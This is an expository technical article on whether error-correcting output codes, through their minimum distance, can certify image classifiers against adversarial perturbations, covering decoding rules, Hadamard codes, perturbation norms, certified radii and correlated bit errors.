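# Minimum distance and adversarial perturbations: can an error-correcting output code certify a classifier?

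## Output codes, minimum distance and small input changes

An error-correcting output code (ECOC), or output code, is a way to sort inputs into many classes using classifiers that each make a two-way decision. The code is a table in which each of the M classes has a row of N bits, called its codeword. Each of the N columns defines the task of one classifier, which must separate the classes with +1 in that column from the classes with −1. To classify a new input, the system runs all N bit classifiers and predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to their combined output. The idea comes from communications engineering, where a receiver can repair a message as long as noise has not flipped too many of its bits.

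That repair property has also made output codes attractive as a defence against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. A theorem gives the number of wrong bits an output code tolerates, but attackers change pixels, and the usual limit is on the size of that change. Whether the theorem applies to such an attacker depends on exactly how the number of wrong bits and the size of the pixel change are defined.

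### Building a code and decoding it by hand

The standard account is Dietterich and Bakiri's 1995 paper, *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*. It treats learning as sending a message, the class, over a noisy channel formed by the features, the training examples and the learning algorithm. Dietterich and Bakiri wanted better accuracy on ordinary data and did not consider attackers. On NETtalk, a task of pronouncing English letters in context, decision trees with an output code got 74.3% of letters right, against 70.0% for a single multiclass tree and 68.6% for one tree per class.

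For a small number of classes their recipe is to use every possible column. Four classes allow 2⁴ = 16 columns of plus and minus signs. Half of these are mirror images of the other half and would give the same classifier with its answers swapped, and one of the remaining eight is constant and separates nothing. That leaves seven:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
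| cat | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| dog | − | − | − | − | + | + | + |
| ship | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| truck | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

Bit 5 separates animals from vehicles. Bit 2 puts cats and trucks on one side and dogs and ships on the other, and its classifier has to learn this split even though neither group is a natural category. Such splits take larger decision trees to learn. On a letter-recognition task, Dietterich and Bakiri's trees for a 207-bit code had an average of 1,606 leaves per bit, compared with 242 for trees that each picked out a single letter. Earlier designers preferred columns with a meaning, such as "contains a vertical line" for handwritten digits, but such tables tend to give some pairs of classes almost identical codewords. In Dietterich and Bakiri's example table for digits, the codewords for 4 and 5 differ in one bit.

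To train the system, the builder relabels the training set once per column. For bit 5, every cat and dog is labeled +1 and every ship and truck −1, and any two-class learner can then be trained on these labels. The N bit classifiers may be separate models or N output units of one network, which is trained with the codeword of the true class as its target. Verma and Swami's *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* tests a single network and an intermediate arrangement of four networks that share no parameters and each produce a quarter of the bits.

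Suppose the seven bit classifiers answer + − + + − − + for a photograph of a ship. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. This string is at distance 3 from the codeword for cat, 5 from dog, 1 from ship and 5 from truck, so the prediction is ship even though bit 1 was wrong. This method, called hard decoding, rounds each output to +1 or −1 and then picks the codeword at the smallest Hamming distance.

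### How many wrong bits a code corrects

The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. In the table above every pair of rows differs in exactly four positions, so d = 4. The minimum distance fixes the number of wrong bits that hard decoding always survives, the unique-decoding radius

t = floor((d − 1)/2).

The proof takes a few lines. Write D(a, b) for the Hamming distance between two strings. Let c be the codeword of the true class and r the string that the bit classifiers produce, with e wrong bits, so that D(c, r) = e. Take any other codeword c′. The route from c to c′ by way of r cannot be shorter than the direct one, so

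d ≤ D(c, c′) ≤ e + D(r, c′), and therefore D(r, c′) ≥ d − e.

If e ≤ t, then 2e ≤ d − 1, which rearranges to d − e ≥ e + 1. Every wrong codeword is then at least one bit farther from r than the true one, so the decoder picks the true class.

The argument applies whichever bits are wrong, and whether the errors come from noise, poor training or a deliberate attack. However, it requires knowing how many bits are wrong, and the code does not determine that number.

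A better decoder cannot extend the guarantee beyond t errors either. In the four-class table, t = 1. If the ship photograph comes out as + + + + − − +, with bits 1 and 2 wrong, the string is two steps from both ship and cat, so no rule based only on the string can determine which is correct. With one more error, in bit 5, the string is one step from cat and three from ship, so it decodes to cat. Some strings with more than t errors still decode correctly. Of the 21 ways to get two bits of the ship codeword wrong, 15 produce a tie and 6 still decode to ship, because in those 6 the two errors do not both move the string closer to the same rival codeword.

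Neural networks usually use a one-hot encoding, with one output per class, set to +1 for the true class and −1 for the rest. This is a poor output code. Any two codewords differ in exactly two positions, as cat and dog differ only in the cat and dog positions. The minimum distance is therefore d = 2 however many classes there are, and t = floor(1/2) = 0, so hard decoding cannot correct even one wrong bit. If the cat output drops to −1 on a picture of a cat, the string is all −1 and is at distance 1 from every codeword.

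### Soft decoding

Hard decoding discards each bit classifier's confidence. Soft decoding keeps the real-valued scores z₁, …, z_N and picks the codeword c with the largest correlation c₁z₁ + … + c_N z_N. If the scores are first rounded to ±1, this is the same as hard decoding, because the correlation of two ±1 strings equals N minus twice their Hamming distance. With a one-hot code, soft decoding picks the class with the largest output. An ordinary classifier is therefore a soft-decoded one-hot code, and t = 0 does not by itself make it fragile.

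Dietterich and Bakiri used soft decoding. They treated each output as the probability b that the bit is one, and chose the codeword with the smallest sum of absolute differences from those probabilities. With z = 2b − 1, the sum equals (N − Σ c_j z_j)/2, so the class with the smallest sum also has the largest correlation.

Soft decoding can correct a hard-decoding error or introduce one. If the ship photograph's scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, −0.9, 0.9, bits 1, 2 and 5 are wrong and hard decoding returns cat. Because the wrong bits all have small scores, the correlation is still higher with ship (3.3) than with cat (2.1). Soft decoding therefore returns ship despite three wrong bits, in a code guaranteed to correct only one. If the scores are instead 0.9, −0.2, 0.9, 0.9, −0.2, −0.2, 0.9, only bit 1 is wrong, so hard decoding must return ship. Soft decoding returns cat, because the correlation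 is 2.4 with ship and 3.0 with cat. The large score on the wrong bit outweighs the small scores on three correct bits. The unique-decoding radius therefore gives no guarantee for soft decoding, even when every score lies between −1 and 1.

Allwein, Schapire and Singer (2000), in *Reducing Multiclass to Binary*, put both rules into one framework. Their loss-based decoding chooses the class with the smallest total loss across the bit classifiers, using the loss function they were trained with. In their four-class, seven-bit example, Hamming decoding picks class 3 with a distance of 1.5 (zeros in the table count as half an error), ahead of class 4 with 2.5. But class 3 contradicts the most confident of the seven outputs, a score of −12. Under an exponential loss, class 3 has a total loss of 162,757 and class 4 has 5.4, so loss-based decoding picks class 4. In their experiments with support-vector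 machines and boosting, loss-based decoding was almost always more accurate than Hamming decoding.

The choice among soft decoders matters less than the choice between soft and hard. Kumoi (2026), in *When Is Product Decoding of ECOC MAP-Consistent?*, asked which rules always return the most probable class when every bit classifier reports its true probability. Adding up the probabilities, which amounts to correlation, does so if and only if all pairs of codewords are the same distance apart. Adding up log-probabilities does so only for tables that contain every split of a given size, such as one class against the rest. Correlation is therefore the safe choice for short codes with a large distance, although the two rules disagree only near ties. In simulations of an eight-class code of the kind described next, they disagreed in 0.145% of cases.

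### Hadamard codes and the running example

Listing every column quickly becomes impractical, since ten classes would need 2⁹ − 1 = 511 bit classifiers. Hadamard matrices give a much shorter code with evenly spaced codewords. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that their position-by-position products sum to zero. Two such rows must differ in exactly half of their positions, so rows of length N all lie at Hamming distance N/2 from one another.

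Sylvester's construction produces these matrices by doubling. Start from the single entry +. At each step write the current matrix H three times and its negative once, with H and H side by side on top and H and −H below. Two steps give

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | + | + | + | + |
| row 2 | + | − | + | − |
| row 3 | + | + | − | − |
| row 4 | + | − | − | + |

where every pair of rows differs in two places. Two more steps give a 16 × 16 matrix whose rows differ in eight.

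The running example is the code that Verma and Swami used for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took the first ten rows of a 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix as codewords. Leaving out the other six rows does not change the distance between those that remain, so the code has

M = 10 classes, N = 16 bits, d = 8 and t = floor(7/2) = 3.

Hard decoding returns the true class whenever at most three of the sixteen bits are wrong. With four wrong bits, another codeword can at worst tie with the true one, and with five, it can be closer than the true one.

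Could a better table of the same size do more? The Plotkin bound shows that it could not. Consider one column, and suppose that a of the M classes have +1 there. The column then separates a(M − a) pairs of classes, which is at most M²/4. Over all N columns the distances between pairs therefore add up to at most NM²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the average distance is at most NM/(2(M − 1)), and the minimum cannot exceed the average:

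d ≤ N·M / (2(M − 1)).

For the running example, the right-hand side is 16 · 10/18 = 8.89. Distances are whole numbers, so no table of ten 16-bit codewords has a minimum distance above 8. For ten classes, d is at most five ninths of N, so t stays below 28% of the bits however many bit classifiers the builder adds. This limit falls towards 25% as the number of classes grows.

In a matrix from Sylvester's construction, the first column is + throughout, so its bit classifier has nothing to learn, and an error in that bit moves the string equally far from every codeword. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, delete this column, which leaves 15 bits and the same d = 8. Where t = 2 is enough, their shorter alternative deletes two rows from the Hadamard code of order 12 and encodes ten classes in 11 bits with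 d = 6.

The choice of rows also affects how well the columns are separated. Dietterich and Bakiri asked for separation between columns as well as between rows, because two bit classifiers with nearly the same task tend to make the same mistakes. The upper half of Sylvester's matrix is one 8 × 8 block repeated side by side, so in the first ten rows, columns 1 and 9, columns 2 and 10, and so on agree on eight of the ten classes. The minimum distance is still 8, as it is for any choice of ten rows.

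Training a modern network on such codewords takes little extra work. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, replaced the one-hot outputs of image-segmentation and object-detection networks with Hadamard codewords, one for each pixel or object. Each output unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the training loss compares the resulting soft codeword with the target. To decode, they correlate the soft codeword with each class's codeword, then replace the vector of correlations with the nearest valid probability distribution. This replacement doesn't change which class ranks first, so the prediction is the same as with soft decoding.

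### Measuring a change to the input

Robustness claims measure the attacker's change in input space. Write the input as a vector x of n numbers and the altered input as x + δ. Four measures of the perturbation δ are in common use:

- L_0, the number of entries of δ that are not zero;
- L_1, the sum of their absolute values;
- L_2, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary Euclidean length;
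- L_∞, the largest absolute value among them.

A perturbation budget ε is the largest size that the attacker may use, and it means nothing until someone says which of the four measures it refers to. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072, and the values usually run from 0 to 1. Two perturbations of such an image show how far the measures can disagree:

| Perturbation | L_0 | L_1 | L_2 | L_∞ |
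|---|---|---|---|---|
| shift all 3,072 values by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| turn one black pixel white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The first change is hard to see, and the second is a visible dot. The two are almost the same size in L_2, but the dot is about 32 times larger in L_∞ and about a thousand times smaller in L_0.

Conversion between L_∞ and L_2 comes up often, because many attacks use the first and many proofs use the second. For any δ with n entries,

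‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √n · ‖δ‖_∞.

With n = 3,072, the factor √n is about 55.4. An L_∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, therefore allows perturbations of L_2 size up to 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. A proof that covers every perturbation up to L_2 size 0.5 does not cover the whole budget. By the inequality, it covers L_∞ changes only up to 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

### Adversarial examples and certificates

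An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ within the budget, that the classifier gets wrong even though it gets x right and a person would see no relevant difference between the two. Such inputs rarely occur by chance. An attack searches for them, usually by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input.

If the attack finds an adversarial example, this proves that the classifier is not robust at x for that budget. If it finds none, robustness remains unproven, because the search may have been too weak to find an example that exists. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands the known attacks and later fails against stronger or just better-tuned ones.

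Brau and colleagues define a classifier as ε-robust at x if its prediction is the same for every input within distance ε of x, and a certificate as a positive radius, computed for that x, at which this property provably holds. A certificate is also called a certified radius. For a linear bit classifier with score z = w·x + b, the radius is |z|/‖w‖_2, because no change with a smaller L_2 size can alter the sign of the score. A score of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 2 give a radius of 0.25. The radius is much harder to compute for deep networks. For networks built from ReLU units, deciding exactly whether a given ε is safe is NP-complete, so practical methods prove a smaller radius than the true one.

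An attack therefore gives an upper bound on the number of images that a classifier labels both correctly and robustly, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose that a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, that the best available attack breaks 300 of those within the budget, and that a certificate covers 400. The classifier is then both right and robust on between 400 and 550 images, of which only 400 are guaranteed. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof can raise the lower one.

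A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be stable too. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. The code's guarantee, in contrast, concerns the correct label, because t counts errors from the codeword of the true class. If two of the sixteen bits in the running example are already wrong on the clean image, the attacker needs only two more errors to reach four.

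## What minimum distance promises and what it leaves unsaid

Hard decoding corrects every pattern of at most t wrong bits, even if an adversary chooses the pattern. The running example has 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 such patterns.

Coding theory treats both random and adversarial noise, and minimum distance measures how well a code corrects the adversarial kind, as a reviewer of Verma and Swami's paper pointed out in an objection. This is easy to miss because a common explanation for the trouble with adversarial examples is that coding theory assumes random noise. Verma and Swami give that explanation in a footnote, where they call the noise in coding theory stochastic and adversarial perturbations non-random. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, trace the two kinds of noise to two founders of the field. In Claude Shannon's model, a fixed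 channel corrupts symbols at random, and a good code only has to succeed with high probability. In Richard Hamming's model, an adversary chooses the errors, and the guarantee from minimum distance belongs to this model. *Unique Decoding of Reed-Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (2025) points out that random errors are a special case of adversarial errors, since an adversary can choose at random.

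Hamming's model does need a limit on the number of errors. According to *Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010), worst-case codes assume nothing else about the channel. An attacker who jams a radio link and can flip at most three bits fits the model, but one who alters a photograph does not, because the budget ε does not directly limit the number of bit errors.

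### The flip count

The missing quantity is the flip count. Let c be the codeword of the true class of x, and let r(x + δ) be the string of rounded outputs on the altered input. Then

B(x, ε) = the maximum of D(c, r(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The maximum runs over single perturbations. If one perturbation flips bit 1 and another flips bit 2, but none within the budget flips both, then B is 1. The count also includes bits already wrong on the clean image, so B(x, 0) is the number of errors before any attack.

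The bridge from pixels to codewords is now one line long:

**If B(x, ε) ≤ t, hard decoding returns the true class for every perturbation within the budget ε.**

This holds because, for any δ within the budget, the string r(x + δ) has at most B(x, ε) wrong bits, which is at most t, so the decoder corrects it. Philippon and Gagné (2023) state the same condition in words in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, where the ensemble withstands an attack if the attack fools at most t bit classifiers. The fooled classifiers must include any that were already wrong before the attack.

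The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Philippon and Gagné later treat t + 1 fooled classifiers as enough to fool the whole ensemble, but this is true only for some error patterns. In the running example, there are 1,820 ways to get four bits wrong. A rival codeword ties with the true one only if all four errors fall among the eight positions where the two codewords differ, which happens in 594 cases. The other 1,226 still decode correctly. With five wrong bits, a rival is strictly closer to the output than the true codeword in 504 of 4,368 cases. A flip count above t therefore means that the code no longer guarantees correct decoding, but an attacker still has to find a perturbation whose errors fall in the right places.

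### A coded network as fragile as the original

A code's minimum distance does not by itself rule out adversarial perturbations of any size. Given any classifier h, however fragile, we can build a coded network that outputs the codeword of h(x). Whenever h is right, all N bits are right. Hard decoding returns h(x) on every input, and so does soft decoding, because a codeword correlates best with itself. The coded network therefore has the same radius as h at every input.

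In the running example, this network's flip count stays at 0 until h first makes a mistake, then jumps to at least 8, skipping the one, two or three errors that the code could have corrected. Since h can be arbitrarily fragile, no formula that uses only M, N, d and the bits' accuracy on clean images can give a positive radius.

Such a network is easy to build by adding one fixed linear layer to an ordinary ten-class network. If the original network assigns probabilities p₁, …, p₁₀ to the classes, the new layer outputs z = p₁c₁ + … + p₁₀c₁₀. Hadamard codewords are orthogonal and have 16 entries, so the correlation of z with c_k is 16p_k. Soft decoding therefore picks the class with the largest probability, as the original network did.

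Nobody would install this layer as a defence, and separately trained bit classifiers will not normally behave like it. But training only requires each bit to be right on the training images, and the copied classifier meets that requirement as well as h does. Any argument that a trained system is more robust than h must therefore rely on some property of its bit classifiers that the copy's bit classifiers lack.

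Ordinary code tables can contain a milder form of the same defect. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2019) shows a table with three classes and four bits in which the last two columns are complements of each other. Both columns separate class 0 from classes 1 and 2, so an attack that fools one bit classifier will also fool the other. The fourth column raises the distance between class 0 and each of the other classes from 2 to 3 but adds no new task for the attacker to defeat.

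A repetition code is the extreme case. Suppose the input is a single number, there are two classes, and each of the 15 bit classifiers outputs + when the number is above 0.50. The codewords are fifteen pluses and fifteen minuses, so d = 15 and t = 7. For an input of 0.51 from the plus class, all fifteen bits are right, but lowering the input by just over 0.01 makes them all wrong. With 1,001 copies the code corrects 500 errors, and the radius is still 0.01.

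If the thresholds are instead spread from 0.36 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, the input 0.51 must fall below the eighth threshold from the top, 0.43, before eight bits are wrong, so its radius rises to 0.08. The decoder takes a majority vote of the fifteen thresholds, which is equivalent to a single threshold at their median, so the gain comes from shifting the threshold rather than from error correction. That shift also reduces the radius of a minus-class input at 0.41 from 0.09 with the repeated classifier to 0.02, and five of its bits are wrong before any attack. The two radii add up to 0.10 in both cases, which is the distance between the two inputs.

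### The ceiling set by the data

That sum is a general limit. Suppose that a classifier labels x₁ and x₂ correctly, that they belong to different classes, and that they have certified radii R₁ and R₂ in the same norm. Then

R₁ + R₂ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

If the sum were larger, some point on the line between the two inputs would lie within R₁ of x₁ and R₂ of x₂, and the classifier would have to give that point both labels. The proof does not depend on the code, so a longer code cannot raise the limit.

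For standard image collections the limit is fairly generous. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L_∞ distance between two training images with different labels. They left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and in Restricted ImageNet. Half of each distance is the largest radius that both images of the closest pair can have:

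| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All the usual budgets are below the limit, so the data do not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images. Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can in principle reach the limit. If inputs of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, the rule "choose the class whose nearest member is closest" is correct within r of every input. But applying the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only a sample of them.

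A designer can keep doubling the code length N and minimum distance d, but the two closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels remain 0.212 apart. A certified radius that kept growing with d would eventually exceed the limit set by that separation, even with the best bit classifiers possible for the data.

### Verma and Swami's argument from logit space

Verma and Swami use soft decoding and base their case for output codes on distances in logit space, the N-dimensional space of the scores z, rather than on t. In one illustration with 32 classes, they hold 29 scores at ±3, in agreement with the codeword of class 0, and vary the other three. With a one-hot code and the usual softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, changing a single score can reduce the probability of class 0 to nearly zero. With a 32-bit Hadamard code, that probability stays high even when several scores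 change by large amounts.

They use the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, to connect scores with pixels. A small change δ in the input changes the scores by about Jδ, whose length is at most ‖J‖·‖δ‖, where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J stretches a vector. If ‖J‖ is the same and the scores must move farther to reach another class, the input must move farther too.

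Suppose the scores for an image are exactly a times its codeword, for some strength a. The nearest point in logit space where a rival codeword at Hamming distance d correlates equally well with the scores is then a√d away. This distance is 1.41a for a one-hot code and 2.83a for the running example, so with equal Jacobians the attacker would need twice the perturbation against the running example.

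The argument assumes that ‖J‖ is comparable across codes. Verma and Swami report observing this on several datasets but do not prove it. The assumption fails for the linear layer described above. Because the codewords are orthogonal and each has length √16 = 4, the layer stretches every difference between two probability vectors by a factor of 4. The targets for different classes move four times as far apart, but ‖J‖ also becomes four times as large, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before. The reviewer who corrected the footnote about noise also suggested that the larger norm of the final layer would cancel the benefit of the code.

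There is also reason to expect ‖J‖ to grow with d in trained networks. Suppose two images from different classes are at L_2 distance Δ, and the network outputs a times the correct codeword on both. The scores must change by at least 2a√d between the images, so ‖J‖ must be at least 2a√d/Δ somewhere on the line between them. Raising d from 2 to 8 doubles this lower bound. Real networks may have Jacobian norms far above it, so the premise could still hold for a particular pair of networks. But the norms could also be similar at the images where someone measures them and differ at the points in between, where an attacker searches.

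Experiments with ordinary one-hot networks confirm that distance in logit space does not alone determine robustness. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) estimated the L_∞ perturbation needed to change a prediction by dividing the gap between two class scores by the L_1 norm of the difference between their gradients. For a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), the formula predicted 55.0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the measured accuracy under their attacks was between 55.6% and 56.2%. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the gap between scores, but the network became more robust because the gradients shrank much more.

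Measuring ‖J‖ at more images would not prove the premise because, as Goodfellow (2018) writes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper's counterexample rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a fragile network. The gradient of the combined system is zero almost everywhere, so a sample of gradients suggests perfect robustness. Rounding removes only some precision from the input, however, and the system is about as fragile as before. Useless gradients can also make attacks fail, and Philippon and Gagné recount that this had inflated Verma and Swami's robustness figures.

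A certificate needs a Lipschitz constant in place of the measured norm: a number L with a proof that the scores change by at most L‖δ‖₂ for every δ in the ball around x. It also needs the actual scores, since a network rarely outputs a perfect multiple of a codeword. Let m be the lead of the predicted codeword c over a rival c′, meaning the difference between their correlations with z, and let D be the Hamming distance between them. The vector c − c′ has length 2√D, so the perturbation can reduce the lead by at most 2√D·L‖δ‖₂. The rival cannot overtake while

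‖δ‖₂ < m / (2√D·L),

and the smallest such value over all rivals is a certified radius. For a one-hot code the formula reduces to the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L, which is the standard result in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Verma and Swami pass the scores through the tanh function before correlating them. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the same L remains valid, but m must then come from the values after tanh.

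L is hard to bound tightly. Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors gives a bound that holds for every input, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes it as typically loose. Methods that compute the exact constant near one input work only for small networks. A bound that holds only within distance ε of x is often tighter, but the certified radius is then the smaller of ε and the value from the formula, as *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes.

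If a = 1 and L = 10, the running example has a certified radius of √8/10 ≈ 0.28, and a one-hot network with the same a and L has a radius of 0.14. If the best provable L for the running example's sixteen outputs is 20 instead, its radius also falls to 0.14.

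## Choosing a code: random errors and shared errors

The minimum distance d is most useful when no adversary chooses the bit errors. A builder can then use d and the accuracy of the bit classifiers to bound how often decoding will fail, and compare code tables by that bound.

### From bit errors to class errors

Allwein and colleagues proved a bound that takes only counting. Hard decoding can fail on an image only if at least d/2 of its bits are wrong. On m training images the bit classifiers make mN predictions. If a fraction e of these is wrong, there are mNe wrong bits, enough to spoil at most mNe/(d/2) images. Therefore

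multiclass training error ≤ (2N/d) · e.

In the running example the factor is 2 · 16/8 = 4. If the average bit classifier is wrong on 2% of the images, 1,000 images produce 320 wrong bits. Each decoding failure requires at least four wrong bits, so decoding fails on at most 80 images, or 8%. A one-hot code for ten classes has a factor of 2 · 10/2 = 10. By the Plotkin bound, no ten-class code has a factor below 3.6, so a longer table could reduce the running example's factor only slightly, from 4 to 3.6 at best.

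The error e also depends on the code, since the splits that increase the distance between rows can be harder to learn. The running example has a better guarantee than the one-hot code only if its average bit error is less than 2.5 times the one-hot code's. The same counting argument applies to attacked images if e is the bit error under attack.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the wrong bits being concentrated on the same images. Suppose instead that each of the sixteen bits is wrong on 2% of images, independently of the others. Then four or more bits are wrong on only 0.024% of images. Nguyen, Khan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ensemble Learning using Error Correcting Output Codes* that with independent errors, the multiclass error falls exponentially as the code gets longer, provided that d/N stays fixed and the average bit error stays below d/(2N). Their formula gives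 a multiclass error of at most 0.16% for the running example at 2% bit error, and at most 0.0003% for a code with twice the length and distance.

Trained bit classifiers do not make independent errors, because a blurred or unusual image is hard for many of them. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues used a ten-bit code with d = 4, which can fail only when two or more bits are wrong. The average bit error was 1.6%. If the errors were independent, about 1.1% of images would have two or more wrong bits, but the coded classifier was wrong on 2.3%. The average correlation between the bit classifiers was about 0.2.

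### Noise in the scores

Kumoi and colleagues model errors as noise in the bit classifiers' scores rather than as wrong bits. For a given input, let θ₁ be the true probability of the most probable class and θ₂ that of the runner-up. An ideal bit classifier would output the total probability p of the classes on its + side. In the model, a real one outputs the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each bit. For each class, the decoder multiplies the probabilities that the bit classifiers assign to its codeword, then picks the class with the largest product. The decoder's excess error is its error rate minus that of an ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable class.

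To see why distance helps, compare the most probable class with one rival at Hamming distance d. Bits on which the two codewords agree add the same amount to both scores. Each of the other d bits gives the most probable class an average lead of, say, g, so the total lead is gd. The noise in those d bits partly cancels and has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The rival wins if the noise exceeds the lead, which takes a deviation of g√d/σ standard deviations and has a probability of at most exp(−g²d/2σ²). Adding up the M − 1 rivals gives

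excess error ≤ (M − 1) · e^(−κd).

If θ₁ is above one half, this holds for any code with κ = ln²(θ₁/(1 − θ₁)) / (2σ²). With ten classes, θ₁ = 0.9 and σ = 2, the bound is 7.2% at d = 8 and 0.06% at d = 16.

Kumoi and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that the distance is necessary. No single bit can favour the most probable class over the runner-up by more than ln((1 − θ₂)/θ₂). If D is the distance between those two codewords, then

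excess error ≥ (θ₁ − θ₂) · Q(√D · ln((1 − θ₂)/θ₂) / σ),

where Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. For θ₁ = 0.5, θ₂ = 0.25 and σ = 1, a one-hot code has an excess error of at least 1.5% on such inputs, however many classes there are. With D = 8 the floor drops to 0.024%. The upper and lower bounds have the same exponent in the limit of many classes for codes that contain every split of n classes against the rest, for a fixed n of at least 2.

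The two analyses rank codes differently. For 16 classes the standard tables compare as follows:

| Code | N | d | 2N/d | Excess error as M grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary numbering of the classes | 4 | 1 | 8 | no guaranteed fall |
| one class against the rest | 16 | 2 | 16 | stays above a constant |
| Hadamard, constant column deleted | 15 | 8 | 3.75 | falls exponentially in M |
| every pair against the rest | 120 | 28 | 8.6 | falls exponentially in M |
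| exhaustive | 32,767 | 16,384 | 4.0 | falls exponentially in 2^M |

The Hadamard result holds only if θ₁ is clearly above one half or the probability left over after the top two classes is spread fairly evenly. In that case, the Hadamard code is the only one in the table that uses about M bit classifiers and has an exponent that grows in proportion to M.

Kumoi and colleagues then tested the prediction on images. They took features from a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, fitted a logistic regression for each bit, and drew random sets of columns to vary d while keeping the number of classes fixed. Nobody knows the ideal error rate on real images, so they measured how far the error exceeded that of a decoder using the whole pool of columns, which understates the true excess.

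| Images | Classes | Excess at d = 1 | Excess at a large distance | Levels off near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 4.4% | 0.07% (d ≈ 38) | d = 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 5.1% | 0.09% (d ≈ 85) | d = 36 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 1.5% | 0.11% (d ≈ 71) | d = 24 |

The error falls as distance grows, as predicted, but the decline isn't cleanly exponential, partly because each average mixes easy images with images near a decision boundary. Very short codes did badly. With 256 ImageNet classes, binary numbering had an error rate of 87.1%, compared with 15.6% for ordinary multiclass logistic regression and 12.8% for a code in which each bit separates one pair of classes from the rest. The pair code needed 32,640 bit classifiers.

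### Effective distance

On CIFAR-100, the code that sets every triple of classes against the rest has 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of the pair code, but its error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher. This result contradicts the independent-noise model, and Kumoi and colleagues looked for an explanation in correlated noise.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise in the N bits. For a given rival, let s be the vector with +1 where only the rival's codeword has a +, −1 where only the most probable class's codeword has one, and 0 where they agree. The noise in the comparison then has variance sᵀΣs, while the lead still grows in proportion to d. The squared ratio of lead to noise is therefore proportional to

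d_eff = d² / (sᵀΣs),

which is the effective distance. If the noise is independent, sᵀΣs = σ²d and d_eff = d/σ², so Hamming distance determines everything. If the bits share their errors, d_eff can be much smaller.

A shared error that raises the log-odds of + by the same amount in every bit cancels when comparing two codewords with equally many pluses. In the running example, nine codewords have eight pluses each, but the tenth, the first row of the Hadamard matrix, has sixteen. Replacing it with one of the six unused rows leaves the minimum distance unchanged and makes the error cancel for every pair of classes.

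Noise attached to a class does not cancel. Suppose a photograph of a dog looks wolf-like, and the features all the bit classifiers use exaggerate the evidence for "wolf". Every bit with wolves on its + side then shifts towards +. In the model, each class i has its own random error with variance σ_c², which enters every bit with class i on the + side.

Let p be the number of positions where only the rival has a +, and q the number where only the most probable class has one, so that p + q = d. The rival's error enters the comparison p times and the other class's error q times. These two errors alone contribute a variance of σ_c²(p² + q²), which is at least σ_c²d²/2. Hence

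d_eff ≤ d² / (σ_c²d²/2) = 2/σ_c².

The cap does not depend on the length of the code. Each additional column adds to the lead but repeats the same class-level error, so the lead and the noise from that error grow at the same rate. With σ_c = 0.5, the cap is 8. If each bit also has independent noise of standard deviation 1, the running example with its first row replaced has an effective distance of 4. Raising d to 80 gives 7.3, and raising it to 800 gives 7.9.

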